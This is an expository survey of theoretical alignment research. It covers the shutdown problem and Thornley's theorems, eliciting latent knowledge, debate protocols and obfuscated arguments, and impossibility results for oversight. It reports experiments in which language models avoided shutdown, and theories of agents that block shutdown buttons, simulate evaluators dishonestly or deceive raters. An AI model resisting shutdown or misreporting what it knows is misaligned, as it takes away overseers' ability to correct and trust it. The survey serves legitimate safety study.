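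A common assumption, which can be wrong, is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If someone eats a doughnut nine times out of ten and a salad otherwise, this implies that the doughnut is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than the salad, even if the person regrets nearly every doughnut. The estimate is also very sensitive to rare choices. Choosing one option 99% of the time implies a difference of 4.6, while choosing it 99.9999% of the time implies 13.8, so an error of one percentage point in predicting behavior can triple the estimate.

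In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that small errors in a model of human behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also found conditions under which the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded in 2024 that even very mild errors in the standard models can have large effects. So assumptions about people make it possible to infer rewards, but those assumptions have to be quite accurate, and behavior alone can't confirm that they are.

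### The shutdown problem

If a system has the wrong values, people might still be able to switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an agent that would let them. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarizes their conditions, such an agent should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
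- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

One early idea was utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's goals so that shutting down and continuing always have the same expected value. Soares and his co-authors found that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working, which violates two of the conditions. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, list objections to several other proposals:

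| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible | It may discover the truth, or the false belief may lead to other false beliefs that make it less capable |
| Make shutdown the agent's goal and useful work the way to earn it | It may behave badly in order to get shut down |
| Use a training algorithm that never rewards avoiding shutdown | It may still resist shutdown in situations that training did not cover |
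| Make the agent prefer to shut down after a fixed time | A period long enough for useful work may be too long to be safe |

Each objection describes a way a proposal could fail, but none is a theorem. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proved a more general result in 2024. He required an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently.

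For example, suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. The agent can reduce this chance to 10% by blocking the button or raise it to 90% by pressing the button itself. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 on average, blocking it is worth 9 and pressing it is worth 1, so the agent blocks it. If the agent valued shutdown more than running, it would press the button.

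Thornley's first theorem reaches the same conclusion without numerical values, from six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
4. Moving probability between two results that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
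5. It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
6. It cares about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself.

Such an agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and tries to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. Further theorems in the same paper show that agents of this kind will often make sacrifices to do so, and that more patient agents will make larger ones.

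An agent that is exactly indifferent between running and shutting down has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, but if its preferences are complete, a small change in what it expects to earn can end that indifference. Complete preferences mean that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down and earning 10 by running. Since it prefers earning 11 to earning 10, it must also prefer earning 11 to shutting down, so it will block the button once it expects to earn 11.

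### Objections to the shutdown theorems

Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts it shows much about agents whose actions would cause a catastrophe. He points out that a shutdown request gives the agent new information. Suppose the request convinces the agent in the example that running has a 20% chance of a disaster worth −100. Running is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also violate the sixth condition, because it objects to ignoring a request.

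Both replies rely on the agent having roughly the right values. Thornley and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that treat a request as evidence about the agent's goal. For these methods to work, the agent must already aim to satisfy its user, which seems to require solving the alignment problem. The theorem therefore remains a serious obstacle for anyone who wants shutdown as a backup in case the values are wrong. But Thorstad is right that an agent with imperfect values can still care enough to stop before a catastrophe.

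Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved another theorem in 2023, assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behavior in its training situations. If a reward function favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutting down with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favors staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. With nine such states, nine times as many functions favor staying on as favor shutdown.

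Thorstad rejects their assumption because trained models apply what they learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if none appeared in its training.

Experiments with language models don't settle the dispute. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore probably caused at least part of the resistance.

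### Dropping complete preferences

Thornley's own proposal is to build agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. They want an agent to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time.

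An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer earning 11 to earning 10 in a long run, yet have no preference between either of these and any short run. Improving the long run then doesn't make the agent prefer it to the short one, so the argument against indifference no longer works. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, in a model where the AI tries to satisfy human preferences and each action comes with a separate shutdown instruction.

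To train agents like this, Thornley and colleagues put them in small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. An agent goes through the same grid many times without remembering earlier attempts. On attempt number i, a coin of value c earns the reward

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is 0.9, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one on its first two attempts. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, for a short one. The agent can't alternate deliberately without a memory, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal strategy for this reward works this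 way.

In the 2024 experiment, shutdown came after four steps by default and after eight if the agent pressed the button. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Ten agents trained with the new reward had an average neutrality of 0.995 and usefulness of 0.900, while ten trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 and 0.936. An agent has a neutrality of 0.199 if it chooses the less common length only about 3% of the time.

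Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to new grids and to language models. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with different designs. The language model read a description of a grid and chose one of five plans.

| Agent trained with the new reward | Usefulness | Compared with ordinary training | Neutrality |
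|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 0.74 | 11% higher | 0.75 |
| A2C network | 0.75 | 18% higher | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | The same | 0.96 |

Cullen and colleagues suspect that the networks trained with the new reward were more useful because random choices kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

A harder test is whether an agent will give up resources to change when it gets shut down, because an agent that won't has little reason to resist. Thornley and colleagues argue that training an agent to choose randomly should make it unwilling to give up resources in this way. Similarly, someone who is content to flip a coin between two options would be foolish to pay to bias the coin. They call the full argument somewhat speculative.

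Cullen and colleagues added such a test by July 2026, using the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that training roughly halved how often the models gave something up to influence their shutdown. For Qwen, the average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01. Llama's average probability dropped from 0.42 to 0.23, and its share of such prompts dropped from 0.53 to 0.00. These are large improvements, but the theory requires an agent that never gives anything up to influence its shutdown, and these small models still did so fairly often.

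Thorstad mainly objects that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. A neutral agent collects 50.5 on average and still scores 1 for usefulness, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding total coins would train a preference for longer runs. They expect agents in the real world to treat their chance of shutdown as fixed and work as well as they can given that chance. But such an agent would not give up anything to stay on, even when staying on would do a lot of good.

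### Eliciting latent knowledge

If a model misbehaves, its operators have to find out before they can shut it down. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the images, but a person who sees only the images would approve. The paper asks how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases.

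The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. A reporter reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. This training can produce two very different reporters. A direct translator finds the model's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera images would believe and reports that.

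Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get all of them right. Both reporters match every label. If a thief later replaces the diamond with a photograph that fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If people had instead made predictable mistakes on ten of the 1,000 labels, the direct translator would match only 990 and the simulator would match them all, so training would favor the simulator.

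Christiano and his co-authors explore the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. The breaker's story has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely. The builder then revises the method, and the game continues. For example:

- The builder gives the people who write the labels AI assistants, so that they can judge harder cases. The breaker answers that the reporter may simulate people with assistants, and some tampering may fool them too.
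- The builder favors simpler reporters, because simulating a person is complicated. The breaker answers that the model's concepts may be so unlike human ones that translating them is even more complicated.
- The builder favors reporters that need less computation. The breaker answers that translating the state of a very large model may take more computation than simulating a person.

A counterexample of this kind shows that a method doesn't meet ARC's standard, which is that it be guaranteed to work. It doesn't show that the method would fail on any model people actually train. A mathematical countermodel doesn't have this limitation, because anyone can check that the fractions satisfy the ordered-field axioms.

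### A theorem about honest reporting

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument about human simulators into theorems. It describes the world as a network of variables that influence each other, some of which the trainers can't observe. A truthful answer gives a variable's actual value, while an honest answer gives the value the agent considers most likely. An evaluation simulator gives the value the evaluator considers most likely.

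By their first theorem on simulators, if the labels contain mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible under the training objective is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest. The second theorem covers perfect labels. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training, then it may produce a simulator.

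The second theorem has the form of a barrier result, with the evaluation simulator as its countermodel. It rules out any guarantee of honesty that rests only on how well an agent's answers do in training. But it shows only that the training method may produce a dishonest agent. The same method may also produce an honest one, and the theorem gives no probability for either. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training favors some solutions over others, as Thorstad argued against Krakovna and Kramar, and nobody knows whether it favors honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which excludes cases where the agent's concepts have no human equivalent.

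### Work on latent knowledge since 2021

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, but none solved the problem. ARC then turned to a less ambitious goal, mechanistic anomaly detection, which means explaining why the camera normally shows a diamond and raising an alarm when a new image seems to have a different explanation. This does not require translating everything the model knows.

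In 2024 Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied a simplified version of this task. An attacker changes how a function behaves on a secret, randomly chosen input, and a defender has to notice when that input arrives. They proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defender can succeed against every function with polynomial-size circuits. An efficient defender does exist for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no tests. The negative result resembles the natural-proofs barrier in form, because in both cases cryptography hides a difference from every efficient test. The result doesn't show that ordinary training would hide a difference this well.

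Other researchers look for knowledge inside models, which Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule out, because it covers only training that depends on behavior. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. Even when the prompt contained Bob, simple statistical tests on the model's internal activity, called probes, could usually recover the right answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which they could not do in the hard case.

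*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest personality to report on a model's answers. If a reviewer who saw only those answers could have written the training reports, the easiest strategy for the model would be to imitate that reviewer. The reports therefore come from another model that also sees the model's hidden instructions and knows which ones made an answer biased. This choice of training data removes the simplest counterexample, a model that imitates a reviewer who sees only the answers, but a model could still learn to predict the reports of a reviewer who has also seen the instructions.

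*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking in deployment for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model is meant to extend the pattern to evaluators better than any used in training. Here too, a model that learned to simulate each level of evaluator separately would fit the same training data, which don't determine how it would respond when asked about an ideal evaluator. The method may still work if models tend to learn the general pattern. Researchers can test this by leaving their best evaluators out of training, as long as some evaluator can tell whether the answers are right.

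## Debate, human judgement and interactive proofs, 2018–2026

If people can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right, a second system might be able to show them any flaws in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. A debate resembles an interactive proof with a person as the verifier, so complexity theory applies to it more directly than to most alignment proposals. Relativization matters here too, because nobody has a formula for human judgement, so theorists treat it as an oracle.

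### The debate game

Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which system wins and which loses, based on which gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide one small point instead of comparing every possible destination. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors leave for experiments to test.

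They also proved a theorem about an idealized version, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge working alone can solve the problems in P, and a judge that checks one system's answer can solve those in NP. Each further statement adds a quantifier. With two statements, debate can settle whether there is a first statement x that the judge accepts whatever the reply y. With polynomially many statements, it can settle every problem in PSPACE.

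For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, so she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second count is wrong, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to split it again. After four splits she might be left claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the debate needs only 1,000 splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that debates can still decide all of PSPACE when the judge looks up only about log n places in the transcript.

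### Human judgement as an oracle

Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE seems to offer the same power with only one AI system, but its protocol uses arithmetization, which fails when the verifier has to consult an oracle. For example, a person who can judge whether a contract clause is fair can't do so once its letters are replaced by arbitrary numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false when computations have access to a black-box oracle.

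The debate theorem still holds after this change, because the debaters only choose values for the quantified variables and the judge can consult an oracle when checking the last statement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as claiming that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Relativizing makes a protocol usable with a human judge, even though relativizing proofs are too weak to settle P versus NP.

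In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a barrier for single-prover protocols. A succinct argument lets a verifier confirm a long computation with much less work than running it. They showed that no succinct argument works for every computation that queries a random oracle, even if the argument is interactive and only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power.

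A similar difficulty separates IP from PSPACE relative to a random oracle. If the result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, a single false answer reverses it, and a verifier who checks only a few answers will probably miss it. An opponent who knows which answer is false can point to it, so the verifier needs to check only that one.

These theorems show that a successful single-prover method has to use some property of human judgement or of the task that a random oracle lacks. They don't prove that a single prover must fail with human judgement, because human judgement is not a random oracle.

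### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computation, which no real AI system has. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the judge does far less work than either.

Suppose the task is to decide whether at least three of four medical studies are sound, and only people can judge soundness. Alice writes out the whole computation in eight lines. Lines 1 to 4 each record a judgement on one study, lines 5 to 7 keep a running total, and line 8 gives the answer. If people would find only the first and fourth studies sound, the total is 2 and the right answer is no.

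Alice has to write at least one false line to reach "yes". If she writes that study 2 is sound, Bob names line 2, a person judges that study, and Alice loses. If she reports the four judgements correctly but writes 3 as the final total, Bob names line 7, and the verifier adds 1 and 1 without asking anyone. Either way, the debate needs at most one human judgement, even with a million studies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give three versions of the protocol. In the table, T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses and l is the length of a question to the judge. The table leaves out constant factors.

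| Version | Each honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice states the halfway point, Bob picks a half, and they repeat | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Alice writes every step and Bob names one | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| The same, when people's judgements vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last two versions use cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that don't see each other's answers. K measures how sensitive the final answer is to the judgements. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. For some computations K is as large as T, and then the protocol saves nothing.

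A constant number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1 and the published constants, the protocol requires about 20 million judgements on a single disputed step, though the paper's Lean version uses different constants.

During training, only the verifier's questions go to people. The debaters predict what people would say. The paper assumes that they predict well and that they can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form that AI systems can judge but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. The debaters would then have to break the argument into parts and expand only the disputed ones.

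### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

Their standard example is a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can tell that this is false, because a quick test can reveal that a number is composite without finding a factor. For instance, if 15 were prime, 2¹⁴ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 15, but it leaves 4. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't find it without factoring x. If he guesses, Alice divides the chosen range again, and he is very likely to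 end up challenging a true statement.

If factoring is hard, this example proves that efficient honest debaters can't always win a debate of this simple recursive kind, so the recursive format alone doesn't guarantee honesty. Like the natural-proofs barrier, the result relies on a cryptographic assumption. It doesn't rule out debate under different rules.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice scores more when Bob's error is larger, but only if she named its direction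 correctly.

In the example with ten ranges, suppose neither debater has any idea which range contains the factor. Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice's overall claim no chance. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. She therefore no longer gains from an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

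Honest provers now face a new difficulty, because a dishonest opponent can split one large error into many small ones. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on ten true subclaims, and Bob dishonestly says it is false. He can again say that exactly one subclaim is false, which makes him wrong by only 0.1 on each. The errors can shrink again in the next round.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors with probability at most ε in each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument with ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If a claim holds when most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only about 4. Their main theorem has two parts:

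- An honest prover who knows the answers to all the subclaims of a stable argument can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate with d rounds, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion.

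An unstable argument therefore loses even when it is correct. This could exclude most mathematical proofs, because a single wrong step invalidates the proof. The paper suggests checking mathematical subclaims with a program such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

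### A lower bound for black-box judgement

Three people who worked on that revision then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. If the majority is really against it, at most 49 papers support it, and at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, knowing nothing about the papers, and have a better than one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice claims that 50 of the 99 support it, one false claim could change which side has the majority, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

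With three layers of such arguments, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate of reaching a false statement that a person can check. After 300 debates, the chance that he has never reached one is below 1%. Checking every paper at every layer would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator had to adapt to the prover's strategy.

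Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with black-box judgement. If the best way of dividing a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d layers, any protocol needs at least about ρᵈ queries to find a flawed subclaim with reasonable probability. This count includes the debaters' own queries, so the bound doesn't contradict the small number of human judgements in doubly-efficient debate.

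This is a full barrier result about an alignment method, because it covers every protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions. For very sensitive arguments, no such protocol can improve on exhaustive search by more than a constant factor. A better protocol would need to use information about how judgements relate to each other.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues make extra assumptions of this kind so that they need only one prover. They first assume that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgements change. The prover commits to all the judgements in advance, using a cryptographic code that prevents later changes, and the verifier checks about 2/ε of them at random. If ε = 1%, the verifier makes 200 checks. If more than 1% of the judgements are false, the chance that the checks find none of the false ones is below 14%, and repeating the protocol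 reduces it further.

Their second protocol needs only one query, but it assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point. A database can be extended in this way, as in algebrization, but nobody knows how to do it for a person. The first assumption is more realistic for human judgement. It is closely related to stability, since both exclude arguments whose conclusions depend on a few judgements.

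### When the judgements are wrong

All these protocols assume that the full procedure would give a good answer if people could carry it out. In a 2025 post on systematic human error, Irving notes that UK AISI and Anthropic have both identified such errors as a weak point of debate. Stability protects against a few scattered mistakes, but not against one that people repeat. If judges always miss the same flaw in 17 of the 66 papers above, an honest debater who points it out will lose.

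UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behavior. A debater trained to win could also learn to predict the judge instead of reporting what it knows, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and an opponent would help only if it could change the judge's mind.

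### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studied the more general question of how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on what they want. In his model, N agents exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agents are rational and cooperative, so the amount of communication required isn't due to deception.

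He proved that the agents can always reach agreement, but that doing so can take exponential resources. His lower bound implies that no protocol avoids this in general when there are exponentially many distinct objectives or agents. If the objectives are unrelated, agreement on one doesn't help with the next, so the agents have to discuss them all. For example, if 40 yes/no features describe a situation and every combination needs its own objective, there are about 1.1 trillion objectives.

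Nayebi's theorem sets a minimum on the resources agents need to reach agreement, and that minimum grows with the number of objectives. The methods it covers may be practical with 50 objectives, but they are effectively ruled out with a trillion. The bound also depends on the objectives being separate. If a few principles determine what people want in all trillion situations, the agents could agree on those principles instead. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of agreement that makes no assumption about how objectives are related, but it doesn't show that human values lack the structure that would make agreement easier.

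### Experiments with debate

The first debate experiment, in 2018, used a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Recent experiments use language models to test whether a weaker judge benefits from hearing stronger debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, because a judge who already knew the answer would otherwise make debate look more effective than it is. People corrected their judgements, but the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall may be due to chance (p = 0.068), but most settings showed no comparable gain. This is a problem for any plan to replace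 human judges with cheaper AI models during training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a use of debate closer to training, in which a weaker judge's verdict becomes the reward for a stronger model's answer. It compares debate with two alternatives: showing the judge only the answer, and consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. As its title indicates, it favors debate. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap between the overseer and the system. Every method's success rate fell as the system became stronger.

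These results support the idea that an opponent can help a weaker judge, at least when the judge is a person. But a good average score on questions with known answers doesn't show that the honest side could find a deliberately hidden flaw. The theorems also suggest a different experiment, which is to measure how often the conclusions of arguments from real AI work depend on a few judgements. Chen, Kalai and Xi list a similar question about their robustness assumption as future work.

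## What a barrier result for alignment would have to show

No theorem yet shows that an alignment technique in current use fails in the hard case, where people can no longer reliably judge a system's work. Such a theorem would need four things:

1. a property that defines the family of techniques, exact enough for a reader to check whether a given technique has it;
2. a precise statement of what counts as success;
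3. a countermodel in which the technique passes its own checks but does not succeed;
4. a reason to think that real systems in the hard case could resemble the countermodel.

Training on human ratings is a good family of methods to test these requirements on, because it is one of the main ways companies train language models. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which output they prefer. Further training then makes the first model produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

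### Defining the family and its success

One possible property is that the training procedure gets all of its information about what people want from their ratings. If people wanted something else but gave the same ratings, the procedure would produce the same model. The training of real language models doesn't quite have this property, because the models learn a lot about people from text before anyone rates their outputs. A theorem about ratings alone would therefore leave open whether learning from text supplies the information that the ratings lack.

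*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) uses a different property, support preservation, which means that a method can make an output less likely but never impossible. If success means that harmful outputs can never occur, no such method works on a model that could produce one at the start. But if a method reduced the chance of a harmful output to one in 10³⁰ per answer, a model that gave a trillion answers a day would take more than two quadrillion years, on average, to produce one. A more useful criterion would limit how often harmful outputs occur, or how much harm they do.

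A criterion can also be impossible to meet for reasons unrelated to training. Ethicists have proved that no ranking of outcomes satisfies certain sets of plausible principles. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that these problems persist when a network learns from human feedback, if its output is a single ranking. Eckersley's alternatives are to give up one of the principles or to make the system represent its uncertainty. If a supervisor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, any ranking of the three will contradict at least one of those preferences. A theorem that required full agreement with this supervisor would therefore not show a limit specific to training on ratings.

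### Countermodels for human ratings

Researchers can already meet the third requirement. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) describes two worlds whose true rewards differ only in a set of hard cases, where people's feedback is unreliable. It proves that no procedure can reliably tell the worlds apart from a limited number of ratings, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Suppose that one of two answering styles is better in every hard case, but raters choose the better one only 51% of the time. Identifying the better style with 95% probability takes about 6,800 ratings of hard cases. If only 1% of all cases are hard and nobody knows which ones, it takes about 680,000 ratings. The same work gets around this limit with an oracle that identifies where feedback is unreliable, so that raters can be asked only about those cases. Even with the oracle, no number of ratings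 is enough if raters choose each style just as often when it is worse as when it is better.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) gives a lower bound on error that more data does not remove. It treats feedback as a two-stage channel, from people's values to their judgements and then to their ratings. For example, it takes 10 bits to single out one of 1,024 equally likely sets of values. If people's judgements convey only 6 of those bits, a standard inequality from information theory implies that any method will choose the wrong set at least 30% of the time.

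A smaller theorem, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), concerns people who want different things. If there are at least two types of user, no method can learn which output has the higher average reward without information about who gave each rating. Suppose that raters prefer output A to output B 55% of the time. Under the usual assumption about how choices reflect values, here are two populations that would produce this result:

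| Population | How often they choose A | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike | 55% | 0.20 |
| Three-quarters mildly prefer A, one-quarter strongly prefer B | 73% and 1% | −0.40 |

A is better on average for the first population and B for the second. This theorem has an exact property, an exact criterion and a countermodel, and people's preferences clearly differ in strength. It therefore meets all four requirements, except that it isn't specific to the hard case. The difficulty arises even when every rater understands the outputs perfectly, and recording who gave each rating can remove it.

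### Why the countermodel has to be realistic

The fourth requirement has no counterpart in mathematics. A proof has to cover every case, so a single countermodel defeats it, even one as artificial as Tao's averaged equation. An engineering method only has to work on the systems people build, so it does no harm if the method would fail on some imaginable model that training never produces.

A countermodel rules out a guarantee even if it is unrealistic. If an unsafe model could have earned the same high ratings from people for its outputs, a company could not argue from those ratings alone that its own model is safe in the hard case. The model might still be safe, but the company would need another argument to show it.

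Countermodels can matter even when they are rare. Training selects for models that score well, so it may find a one-in-a-million bad model if that model scores slightly higher than the rest. Predictable mistakes by raters can give a bad model this advantage, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem on evaluation simulators.

Training can also go wrong when raters see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) defines two such failures. In deceptive inflation, a system makes its performance look better than it is. In overjustification, it puts too much effort into making a good impression. Both could plausibly happen in real training, but nobody knows how often they would, so the fourth requirement is the one that researchers can't fully meet today.

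### Programs that no checker can judge

The most widely repeated impossibility argument about AI safety comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

This applies to safety because, for any program P, one can write a second program that runs P harmlessly and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a checker that could judge the safety of every program would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible. They assumed that such a system would include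 every program that a universal machine can run.

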